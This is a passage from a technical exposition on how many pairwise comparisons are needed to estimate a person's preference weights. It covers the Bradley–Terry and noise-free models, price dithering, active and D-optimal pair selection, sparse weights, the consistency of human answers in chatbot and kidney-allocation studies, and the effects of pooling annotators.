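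Ge and colleagues point out that all of this depends on the assumed answer curve. Suppose a person picks the answer with a source 99.9% of the time and the answer with a list 90% of the time. A logistic curve turns these frequencies into gaps of 6.9 and 2.2, which puts v* at 17.6 degrees. Thurstone's normal curve gives gaps of 3.1 and 1.3, which puts v* at 22.5 degrees. Collecting more answers to the same comparisons would never show which curve is right.

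A third comparison can test the curve by pairing an answer that has a source but no list with one that has a list but no source. The logistic curve predicts that the person picks the answer with the source 99.1% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 96.5%.

### When preferences are strong

Choice frequencies stop being useful when the person almost never goes against their preference. Multiplying the first person's weights by 20 gives w = (20, 10). The smallest non-zero gap between two answers is then 10, and the person goes against their preference in only about one of 59,000 random comparisons. Until the first such choice, the learner can identify little more than the cell. With Gaussian features, by contrast, a higher β makes the direction easier to learn.

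Chardon and colleagues show that the effect of discrete features on the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) depends on the direction of v*. They consider independent features that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the person cares about only one feature, the log-odds are β or −β in every comparison, so each answer is wrong with probability at most exp(−β), and the chance of any wrong answer among k comparisons is at most k exp(−β). If no answer is wrong, v* fits them all and the MLE doesn't exist. The MLE therefore exists with probability at most 10% when k is at most 0.1 exp(β), which is about 2,200 comparisons at β = 10 and 48 million at β = 20. For ten Gaussian features and β = 20, the threshold for the MLE to exist is near βn = 200 comparisons.

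Binary features can still determine the direction when the person cares about only one feature. If two answers agree on that feature, the person picks at random, and an even split shows that the other weights are close to zero. The MLE still doesn't exist, but only because the data put no upper limit on the first weight, so the direction is clear. The person with w = (20, 10) doesn't make these random choices, because every difference between two answers matters to them.

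The opposite extreme is a person who weights all n features equally. Chardon and colleagues prove that the MLE then behaves as it does with Gaussian features, up to powers of ln β, as long as β is at most of order √n. It exists with probability at least 1 − δ once

k ≥ Cβ ln⁴(β) (n + ln(1/δ)).

The proof requires near-ties between options that still differ along every direction other than v*. Getting near-ties is the easier part because the sum of the features is approximately normal, so gaps as small as about 1/√n occur about as often as they would with Gaussian features.

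For the second part, Chardon and colleagues shuffle the entries of x at random. The shuffled vector is as likely as the original and, when the weights are equal, has the same utility gap. But its component along any other direction usually changes. So even near-ties vary enough to detect an error in any direction. The theorem's constants are enormous, so it shows how the number of comparisons grows but can't be used to calculate that number.

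The limit of √n is necessary when the weights are equal. If n is odd, a sum of n terms of ±1 is never zero, so the utility gap is always at least 1/√n. The previous argument then applies with β/√n in place of β, so with up to 0.1 exp(β/√n) comparisons, the MLE exists with probability at most 10%. For 25 features and β = 100, this bound is again 48 million comparisons, although βn is only 2,500.

Equal weights put all utility gaps on a grid with a spacing of 2/√n. Most unequal but spread-out weights are more favorable for near-ties because they also produce gaps between the grid points. Chardon and colleagues use a 2012 theorem by Bo'az Klartag and Sasha Sodin to show that, for a typical direction, near-ties occur at about the Gaussian rate down to gaps of order 1/n. This result covers only the first part of the argument, so it doesn't prove that the MLE keeps its Gaussian behavior up to β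 of order n.

### Moving the tipping point

Noise-free answers become more informative if the researcher adds a known amount to the utility of one option. Suppose the person pays for the answer they pick, and express their weights in dollars. With u = (1, 0.5), a source is worth a dollar to them and a list 50 cents. If τ is the discount on the first answer relative to the second, the person picks the first when

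x·u + τ > 0.

Suppose the first answer contains a list and costs 40 cents more than the second, but is otherwise the same, so τ = −0.40. The person who values a list at 50 cents chooses the first answer and the person who values it at 30 cents chooses the second, so this one comparison distinguishes them, even though they always made the same choices when both answers were free.

Engineers call this technique dithering. It also reveals the length of u, because doubling all the weights changes how much the person is willing to pay.

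Suppose τ is uniform between −L and L, and this range covers all utility gaps. Two people with weights u and u′ then choose differently in a given comparison if −τ falls between x·u and x·u′, which has probability

|x·(u − u′)|/(2L).

Averaged over comparisons, this is proportional to the distance between u and u′ as long as the features vary in every direction. Near-ties in x·u no longer matter because the offset creates new ones. For u = (1, 0.5), u′ = (1, 0.3) and L = 1.5, the two people choose differently in 1 in 30 comparisons, so 89 random comparisons separate them with 95% probability.

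For noise-free answers, Dirksen and Mendelson prove that on the order of

(n ln(e/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε

comparisons are enough to find every u of length at most 1 to within ε. This is the Gaussian rate for noise-free answers, apart from the factor ln(e/ε). The features need to be isotropic and symmetric, with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and L has to be at least a certain constant. There is no condition on the largest weight, so the result covers the ±1 features that caused the original problem. For heavier tails, only the confidence term gets worse, rising to ln(1/δ)/ε².

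The estimate is the vector that contradicts the fewest answers. When the answers are noise-free, linear programming finds a vector that contradicts none. The guarantee still holds if a small share of the answers are wrong, up to a constant times ε/L, even if an adversary chooses which ones to reverse. But finding the vector that contradicts the fewest answers may then be computationally hard.

Averaging is easier and works with dithering too. The person picks the first option with probability (L + x·u)/(2L), so the expected value of Ly is x·u. *High Dimensional Statistical Estimation under Uniformly Dithered One-bit Quantization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds its estimators on this identity. Because Ly is a very noisy but unbiased estimate of the utility gap, the learner can use it in an ordinary least-squares regression. The features don't have to be Gaussian or isotropic, as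 long as they vary enough in every direction.

For two binary features, u = (1, 0.5) and L = 1.5, averaging reaches a typical angular error of 0.1 after 360 comparisons. Its error falls only as 1/√k, because it treats the offset as noise and ignores the value of τ in each comparison. Dirksen and Mendelson prove a rate of n/ε², up to logarithmic factors, for a version of averaging that limits the length of the estimate and allows random disturbances as large as the utilities.

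Unlike maximum likelihood, dithering with averaging does not require the learner to know the distribution of these disturbances. Chen and colleagues assume only that the disturbances have mean zero, do not depend on the features and rarely take very large values. The researcher chooses the distribution of the offset, which replaces the assumed answer curve.

### What an offset must satisfy in a study with people

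The range of the offset has to match the preferences. If it is too narrow, some choices never change. With discounts of at most 25 cents, the two people who value a list at 50 cents and 30 cents, respectively, would again always make the same choices. If it is too wide, the price decides most comparisons by itself. Discounts of up to 15 dollars instead of 1.50 would raise the number of comparisons needed to tell these two people apart from 89 to about 900. A short pilot study can show the prices at which people start to change their choices.

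The price steps must also be small. Prices in whole dollars would turn the offset into another discrete feature, and the same two people would again make identical choices. With steps of 10 cents, they choose differently when the price difference is 40 cents.

Averaging requires the researcher to draw the offset independently of the features. Real prices usually aren't independent of the features, because better products cost more. Suppose answers with a source cost an extra 50 cents on average, and the learner ignores this when averaging. The source then appears to be worth 50 cents, the same as a list, instead of a dollar, and the estimated direction is 45 degrees instead of 26.6. A learner that uses the actual price in each constraint avoids this bias, but still needs prices to vary enough for every kind of difference between answers.

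The least certain condition is about how people respond to prices. The model assumes that a discount of 80 cents is worth twice as much to a person as one of 40 cents. Someone who cares little about money in general isn't a problem, because this multiplies all their dollar weights by the same number and leaves the direction unchanged. But someone who ignores any difference under 50 cents has a tipping point that small discounts can't move. A person may also take a high price as a sign of quality, so the offset would change how they judge the answer itself.

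Some studies can't use money, such as those that ask participants to choose between two kidney patients. A feature such as waiting time, recorded in days, can serve the same purpose. The researcher can vary it in small steps until the participant switches to the other patient. This gives each of the other weights relative to the weight on waiting time. The method fails if a participant gives waiting time no weight, or cares so much about dependents that no realistic difference in waiting time would change their choice.

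## Planning a study with people: chosen pairs, sparse preferences and imperfect answers

Most of the counts so far assume that pairs are chosen at random. The learner can often predict the answer to a random pair from earlier answers. In the two-feature example, only about 11 of the first 232 answers were expected to shrink the feasible arc. A researcher can avoid most of these uninformative comparisons by choosing each pair after seeing the earlier answers.

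### Binary search over directions

With two features and noise-free answers, the best next pair is one whose boundary line cuts the feasible arc in half. Each answer then halves the arc, starting from the full circle, so after k answers the arc's midpoint is within π/2^k of v*. Five comparisons guarantee an error below 0.1, and nine guarantee an error below 0.01. Random pairs take 46 and 470 comparisons to reach the same errors with only 95% confidence.

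On a rating scale, choosing the pairs reduces the number of comparisons needed but does not make the cells smaller. The 0-to-3 scale has 32 cells, so five well-chosen comparisons are enough to find the one that contains v*. With random binomial ratings, finding it can take 1,022 comparisons.

Ge and colleagues extend the search to n features, for non-negative weights that sum to 1. To find out whether the weight on one feature exceeds t, the researcher shows a pair in which the first option is ahead by 1 − t on that feature and behind by t on all the others. The utility gap is then exactly the weight minus t. Ge and colleagues search along n − 1 perpendicular axes until the remaining region fits into a cube with sides of 2ε/√(n − 1). Half the diagonal of this cube is ε, so its center is close enough to the true weights. The whole search takes of order

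n log(√n/ε)

comparisons. The tolerance appears only inside the logarithm, whereas random pairs need of order n/ε.

Learning the weights takes a few more questions when they can be positive or negative. With ten features, ten comparisons that each vary a single feature reveal the signs, and nine more find the largest weight. Binary search then determines the ratio of every other weight to the largest. The table compares the resulting totals with the typical count for random pairs and with a lower bound for chosen pairs. The lower bound holds because k answers can lead to at most 2^k different estimates.

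| Error ε | Binary search | Random pairs, center of region | Lower bound for chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 139 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 1,390 | 51 |
| 0.001 | 118 | 13,900 | 81 |

All of this assumes that the researcher can construct a pair with any feature differences. That is easy for fictional kidney patients but hard for chatbot answers, which someone would have to write to match the chosen differences.

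### Why near-ties lose their value

As the search narrows, the utility gaps in its questions approach zero. A perfectly consistent person still answers these questions correctly, but a Bradley–Terry person with β = 3 picks the better option 95% of the time when the gap is 1 and only 57% when it is 0.1. If the learner treated a single answer at the smaller gap as final, it would discard the true vector 43% of the time.

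Ge and colleagues therefore repeat each question and take the majority answer. For the gap of 0.1, about 120 repetitions make the majority correct 95% of the time. If the answers split almost evenly, they stop searching along that axis, because such a split shows that the true weights lie near the boundary.

Their theorem gives the total number of comparisons as of order ln(1/δ)/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the probability of a correct answer at a gap of ε/√(n − 1). This is too low, because the proof requires that many repetitions for each of roughly n log(√n/ε) questions. For Bradley–Terry answers, p₀ − ½ is about βε/(4√n), so the total grows at least as fast as n²/(β²ε²). When β is small, random Gaussian pairs need only on the order of n/(β²ε²) comparisons.

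The extra factor of n comes from the length of the difference vectors, not from repetition itself. These vectors have a length of about 1 in the binary search, compared with about √n for isotropic Gaussian ones. A near-tie reveals much more when the two options are very different than when they are similar.

### Optimal design

For a single comparison, the Fisher information about an error in a direction w perpendicular to v* is

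β² (x·w)² p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the person picks the first option. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, conclude from the same formula that a good pair needs both a large difference in features and an uncertain outcome. For the person with weights (−0.6, 0.8) and β = 3, four possible comparisons give:

| Difference vector | Utility gap | Information |
|---|---|---|
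| (4, 3) | 0 | 56 |
| (1, 1) | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| (3, 1) | −1 | 3.7 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 0.25 |

One answer about (4, 3) is worth 14 answers about (1, 1). As an exact tie, however, it carries no information about β.

With more features, the contributions add up to a matrix,

J = β² Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

and the researcher has to decide what makes this matrix large. D-optimal design maximizes its determinant, which minimizes the volume of the confidence region around the estimate. A-optimal design minimizes the trace of the inverse, which is the sum of the error variances. E-optimal design maximizes the smallest eigenvalue and so protects the direction about which the data say least.

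When every comparison has the same p(1 − p), D-optimal design also minimizes the worst-case prediction variance. Let M be the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons in the design. The variance of the predicted gap for x is proportional to xᵀM⁻¹x. The average of this quantity over the design is always n, so its maximum over the available comparisons is at least n. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, which *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates, a D-optimal design achieves a maximum of exactly n.

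Choosing pairs saves a larger share of the comparisons when the person answers more consistently. Suppose there are ten features and the longest available difference vector has length √10, the typical length for isotropic Gaussian features. The ideal comparisons are then ties with difference vectors of this length, spread evenly over the nine directions perpendicular to v*. For β = 3 and ε = 0.1, this design takes 360 comparisons, such as nine questions asked 40 times each, instead of the 870 for random pairs. For β = 0.5, the count falls only from 15,250 to about 13,000, because this person's answers to random pairs are nearly all uncertain too.

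These savings assume that the researcher already knows v* well enough to construct ties. In practice, each round of questions has to rely on the estimate from the previous round. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) avoids the need for an estimate by leaving out the factors p(1 − p) and using only the smallest eigenvalue of the unweighted matrix, but this criterion does not favor near-ties.

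### Tests of active selection

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules on chatbot data. They trained small neural networks as reward models and applied the Fisher information to the linear last layer. They used each rule to select 125 to 1,000 pairs per round from 20,000 candidates. D-optimal selection gave the best and most stable results with all three language models and both datasets, and small batches worked better than large ones. The labels came from existing reward models instead of people, so the experiment did not test how well the rules work when people answer inconsistently.

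Other results depend on the goal. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used as little as one-sixth of the labels to train chatbots that matched or exceeded those trained on fixed datasets. Their new selection rules favor pairs with large predicted quality gaps rather than near-ties. Such pairs are useful for teaching a chatbot what a good answer looks like, but they provide little information about the exact weights. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares active selection with random pairs at equal budgets, for a method that trains a chatbot directly on preferences. It notes that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive when the chatbot starts from strong pretraining.

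Pukdee and colleagues define coverage as a measure of how well the comparisons connect the items. For linear preferences, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. In simulations with 16 items, choosing pairs to increase coverage improved accuracy when the items' scores were far apart, but no increase was enough to help when the scores were close together.

For moral preferences, Keswani and colleagues simulated people with 3 to 15 features and up to 50 comparisons. One active method asked about the pair closest to the current decision boundary. The other, a Bayesian method, asked the question with the highest expected information. Both beat random pairs as long as the person's weights were stable and linear. The advantage then depended on what went wrong:

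- When the weights changed partway through, the Bayesian method recovered well with five features. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both methods were often no better than random pairs, and sometimes worse.
- When the person decided by if-then rules, or used features that the learner could not see, the advantage shrank or disappeared.
- When noise affected only the comparison of utilities, the Bayesian method kept its lead even at high noise levels.
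- When the person drew slightly different weights for every comparison, neither method did better than random pairs at almost any noise level.

The formula for a near-tie suggests one reason for the last result. If the weights vary, the noise in the utility gap grows in proportion to the length of x, so a large difference between two options adds as much noise as information.

A researcher who isn't sure that preferences are stable and linear can use both chosen and random pairs. Keeping some random pairs separate from the chosen ones also lets the researcher test whether the fitted weights predict ordinary comparisons.

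### When only a few features matter

A person choosing between chatbot answers may respond to only 10 features out of 1,000. If the researcher knew which 10, the other 990 would not affect the number of comparisons needed. Finding those 10 takes fewer comparisons than estimating all 1,000 weights. The number of comparisons needed to identify the right s features out of n grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of possible sets, which is at most s ln(en/s).

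Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, prove that this is the correct rate for random answers with bounded log-odds. Measured in the covariance norm, the best possible squared error is of order

s ln(n/s)/k,

compared with n/k without sparsity. For s = 10 and n = 1,000, the dimension term falls from 1,000 to about 46. These numbers leave out constants, so the actual saving can differ from this factor of 22.

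The best-fitting vector with at most s non-zero weights reaches this rate. Finding it can mean trying every set of s features, and there are about 2.6·10²³ ways to choose 10 out of 1,000. A practical alternative is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values to the usual logistic loss. In k comparisons, chance makes some irrelevant features look useful, and the largest of n of these effects is of order √(ln n/k). A penalty slightly above this level sets most irrelevant weights to exactly zero, and the researcher can choose it without knowing s.

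For this penalized estimator, Yao and colleagues prove two upper bounds on the squared error. The first is of order √(s ln n/k) and holds however the features are correlated. The second improves this to s ln n/k, and also applies to the weights themselves, if any change concentrated on a few weights noticeably affects the utility gaps. Two nearly identical features violate this condition, because the data can't show which one the person cares about.

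Yao and colleagues also tested the penalty on human choices between chatbot answers. It raised prediction accuracy by 0.9% when they retrained the whole language model, and by at least 3% when they trained only the final layer with its 2,048 features. On one dataset, the fitted vector used about 4.5% of the features with 800 comparisons and 7.5% with 3,200. This increase would make sense if many features have small weights that can be detected only with more data.

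When answers are noise-free, small non-zero weights can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. If exactly s weights are non-zero, the error falls as s/k, up to logarithms. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan, July 2026) studies a weaker assumption, that the absolute weights of the unit vector v* add up to at most √s. Every unit vector with s non-zero weights satisfies it, but so do some with one large weight and thousands of tiny ones. Earlier work had reached an error of order (s/k)^(1/3) for this class, and the paper proves that no method can do substantially better. Reaching error ε therefore takes of order s/ε³ comparisons instead of s/ε, which is a hundred times as many at ε = 0.1.

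A counting argument explains the cube root. Suppose a person has one dominant weight and many tiny ones with a combined length of r. The tiny weights can change only near-ties, where the dominant feature leaves a gap of at most about r, and k comparisons contain about kr of these. The assumption allows about s/r² tiny weights. If there are more tiny weights than near-ties, they can be chosen to cancel out in every near-tie, because a homogeneous linear system with more unknowns than equations has non-zero solutions. The person then answers exactly like someone without the tiny weights. This is possible when kr is below s/r², which means r is below (s/k)^(1/3).

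The lower bound also holds with dithering, the random offset that made discrete features informative. The bound applies to the hardest v* for a given set of comparisons, so a typical person's preferences may be easier to learn. Assuming approximate sparsity helps only when n is larger than about s/ε². With fewer features, the ordinary count of n/ε is already lower than the count under that assumption.

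### How consistently people repeat their choices

A researcher needs a rough value of β to plan a study, and the simplest way to get one is to ask some questions twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with pairs of chatbot answers. Ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). They repeated their choice 74% of the time when they had first called the answer much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better.

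If a person judges the same pair twice, independently choosing a given answer with probability p each time, the two choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. If the utility gaps are normally distributed, the same rate corresponds to a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model with β of about 1.8. Learning ten weights to within ε = 0.1 would then take about 1,700 random comparisons. This estimate is rough because, with only 75 repeated judgments, β could easily be 1 or 3, which would change the count to 4,400 or 870.

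The same study then trained and tested only on the 291 of 821 pairs with a clear preference. This makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the near-ties that are most informative about the weights.

People seem more consistent in simple moral choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Their main analysis covers 52 people and six comparisons that appeared twice in every session. Participants made their own most common choice over 99% of the time on the three easy comparisons and 86% to 88% of the time on the three controversial ones. This measure slightly overstates consistency, since someone who answered a comparison 20 times by flipping a coin would still make their most common choice about 59% of the time on average.

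The pattern broadly fits random utility models. Choices on the controversial comparisons were less stable when the fitted weights gave the two patients similar utilities. Participants also took longer when they went against their usual choice, so haste doesn't explain the inconsistency. In one comparison, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, while the usual choice took 9.1.

Some of the variation between sessions may reflect changing weights. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session. On average, two logistic models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible comparisons. For simulated participants who always followed one fixed rule, agreement was 89%, so most of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to 60 or fewer answers. The remaining six percentage points of disagreement reflect inconsistent answers, changes in the weights, or both.

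More comparisons in one session reduce the error from noisy answers. But if a person's weights change from day to day, a long session only gives a precise estimate of that day's weights. To learn the person's average weights, the researcher has to spread the questions over more days.

### What the fitted model converges to

A person may also have stable preferences that no linear utility describes. Suppose someone likes longer answers up to 300 words but dislikes any length beyond that. Comparisons among short answers give length a positive weight, and comparisons among long answers give it a negative one. More data makes both estimates more precise, and each is correct for the comparisons it came from.

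Pukdee and colleagues prove the general result that, as the number of comparisons grows, the fitted Bradley–Terry model approaches the one whose choice probabilities are closest to the person's actual ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs in the data, so a pair that appears twice as often counts twice as much. The limit therefore depends on which pairs the researcher shows, and active selection can change the model that is eventually learned as well as the speed of learning.

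Their simulation separates the two kinds of error. Increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted choice probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the data followed the Bradley–Terry model, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they did not. The fitted scores approached the same target in both cases, so most of the remaining error in the second case came from the model's form.

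If b is the angle between the limit and the vector the researcher wants, the typical total error is about

√((n − 1)/(k I(β)) + b²).

With ten features, β = 3 and b = 0.2, the total is 0.22 after 870 comparisons and still 0.20 after 8,700. More comparisons of the same kind cannot reduce b, but adding a missing feature or an interaction between two features can.

### Pooling people with different preferences

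Few people will answer a thousand questions, so researchers often combine the answers of many. Suppose person A has the weights (−0.6, 0.8) and likes clear, short answers, while person B has the weights (0.8, 0.6) and likes long, clear ones. Each answers half of the comparisons, and x is isotropic Gaussian. The average of the terms y x then converges to

(c_A v_A + c_B v_B)/2,

where c_A and c_B are the constants that measure how consistently each person answers. By Stein's lemma, a logistic fit converges to the same direction.

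If both people are equally consistent, this direction is (0.14, 0.99). The pooled estimate gives length little weight, although length matters to both people. It is 45 degrees from each person's vector and mispredicts a quarter of each person's preferences, however many comparisons they make. If A has β = 1 and B has β = 10, the estimate is about 28 degrees from B and 62 degrees from A. Pooling therefore gives more influence to people who answer more consistently.

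Disagreement between people also looks like noise. Even if A and B never make a mistake, the logistic fit to their combined answers has a β of about 1.7, close to the value inferred from the repeated chatbot judgments. A study can distinguish disagreement from noise only by repeating questions to the same person.

In one pair from the kidney study, for example, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time overall, which a pooled model would represent as a tie. Yet individual participants made their own most common choice 86% of the time, so most of them had a definite preference.

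Collecting one answer from each of several people leaves this question open. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats this figure as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on the labels. The true limit can be higher, because a model can always predict the more popular choice. If a share p of experts prefers one report, that prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This is never less than p² + (1 − p)², the probability that two experts agree. With 71.4% agreement, the best possible accuracy could be as high as 83%.

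Pooling can still be worthwhile when each person answers few questions. Combining the answers of two equally consistent people halves the variance of the estimate but adds a bias of half the angle between their preference vectors. For small angles, pooling reduces the typical error only if that angle is less than √2 times the error of an individual estimate. With ten features, β = 3 and 100 comparisons each, an individual estimate is off by about 17 degrees, so pooling helps if the two vectors are less than 24 degrees apart. With 1,000 comparisons each, the vectors would have to be within 8 degrees of each other.
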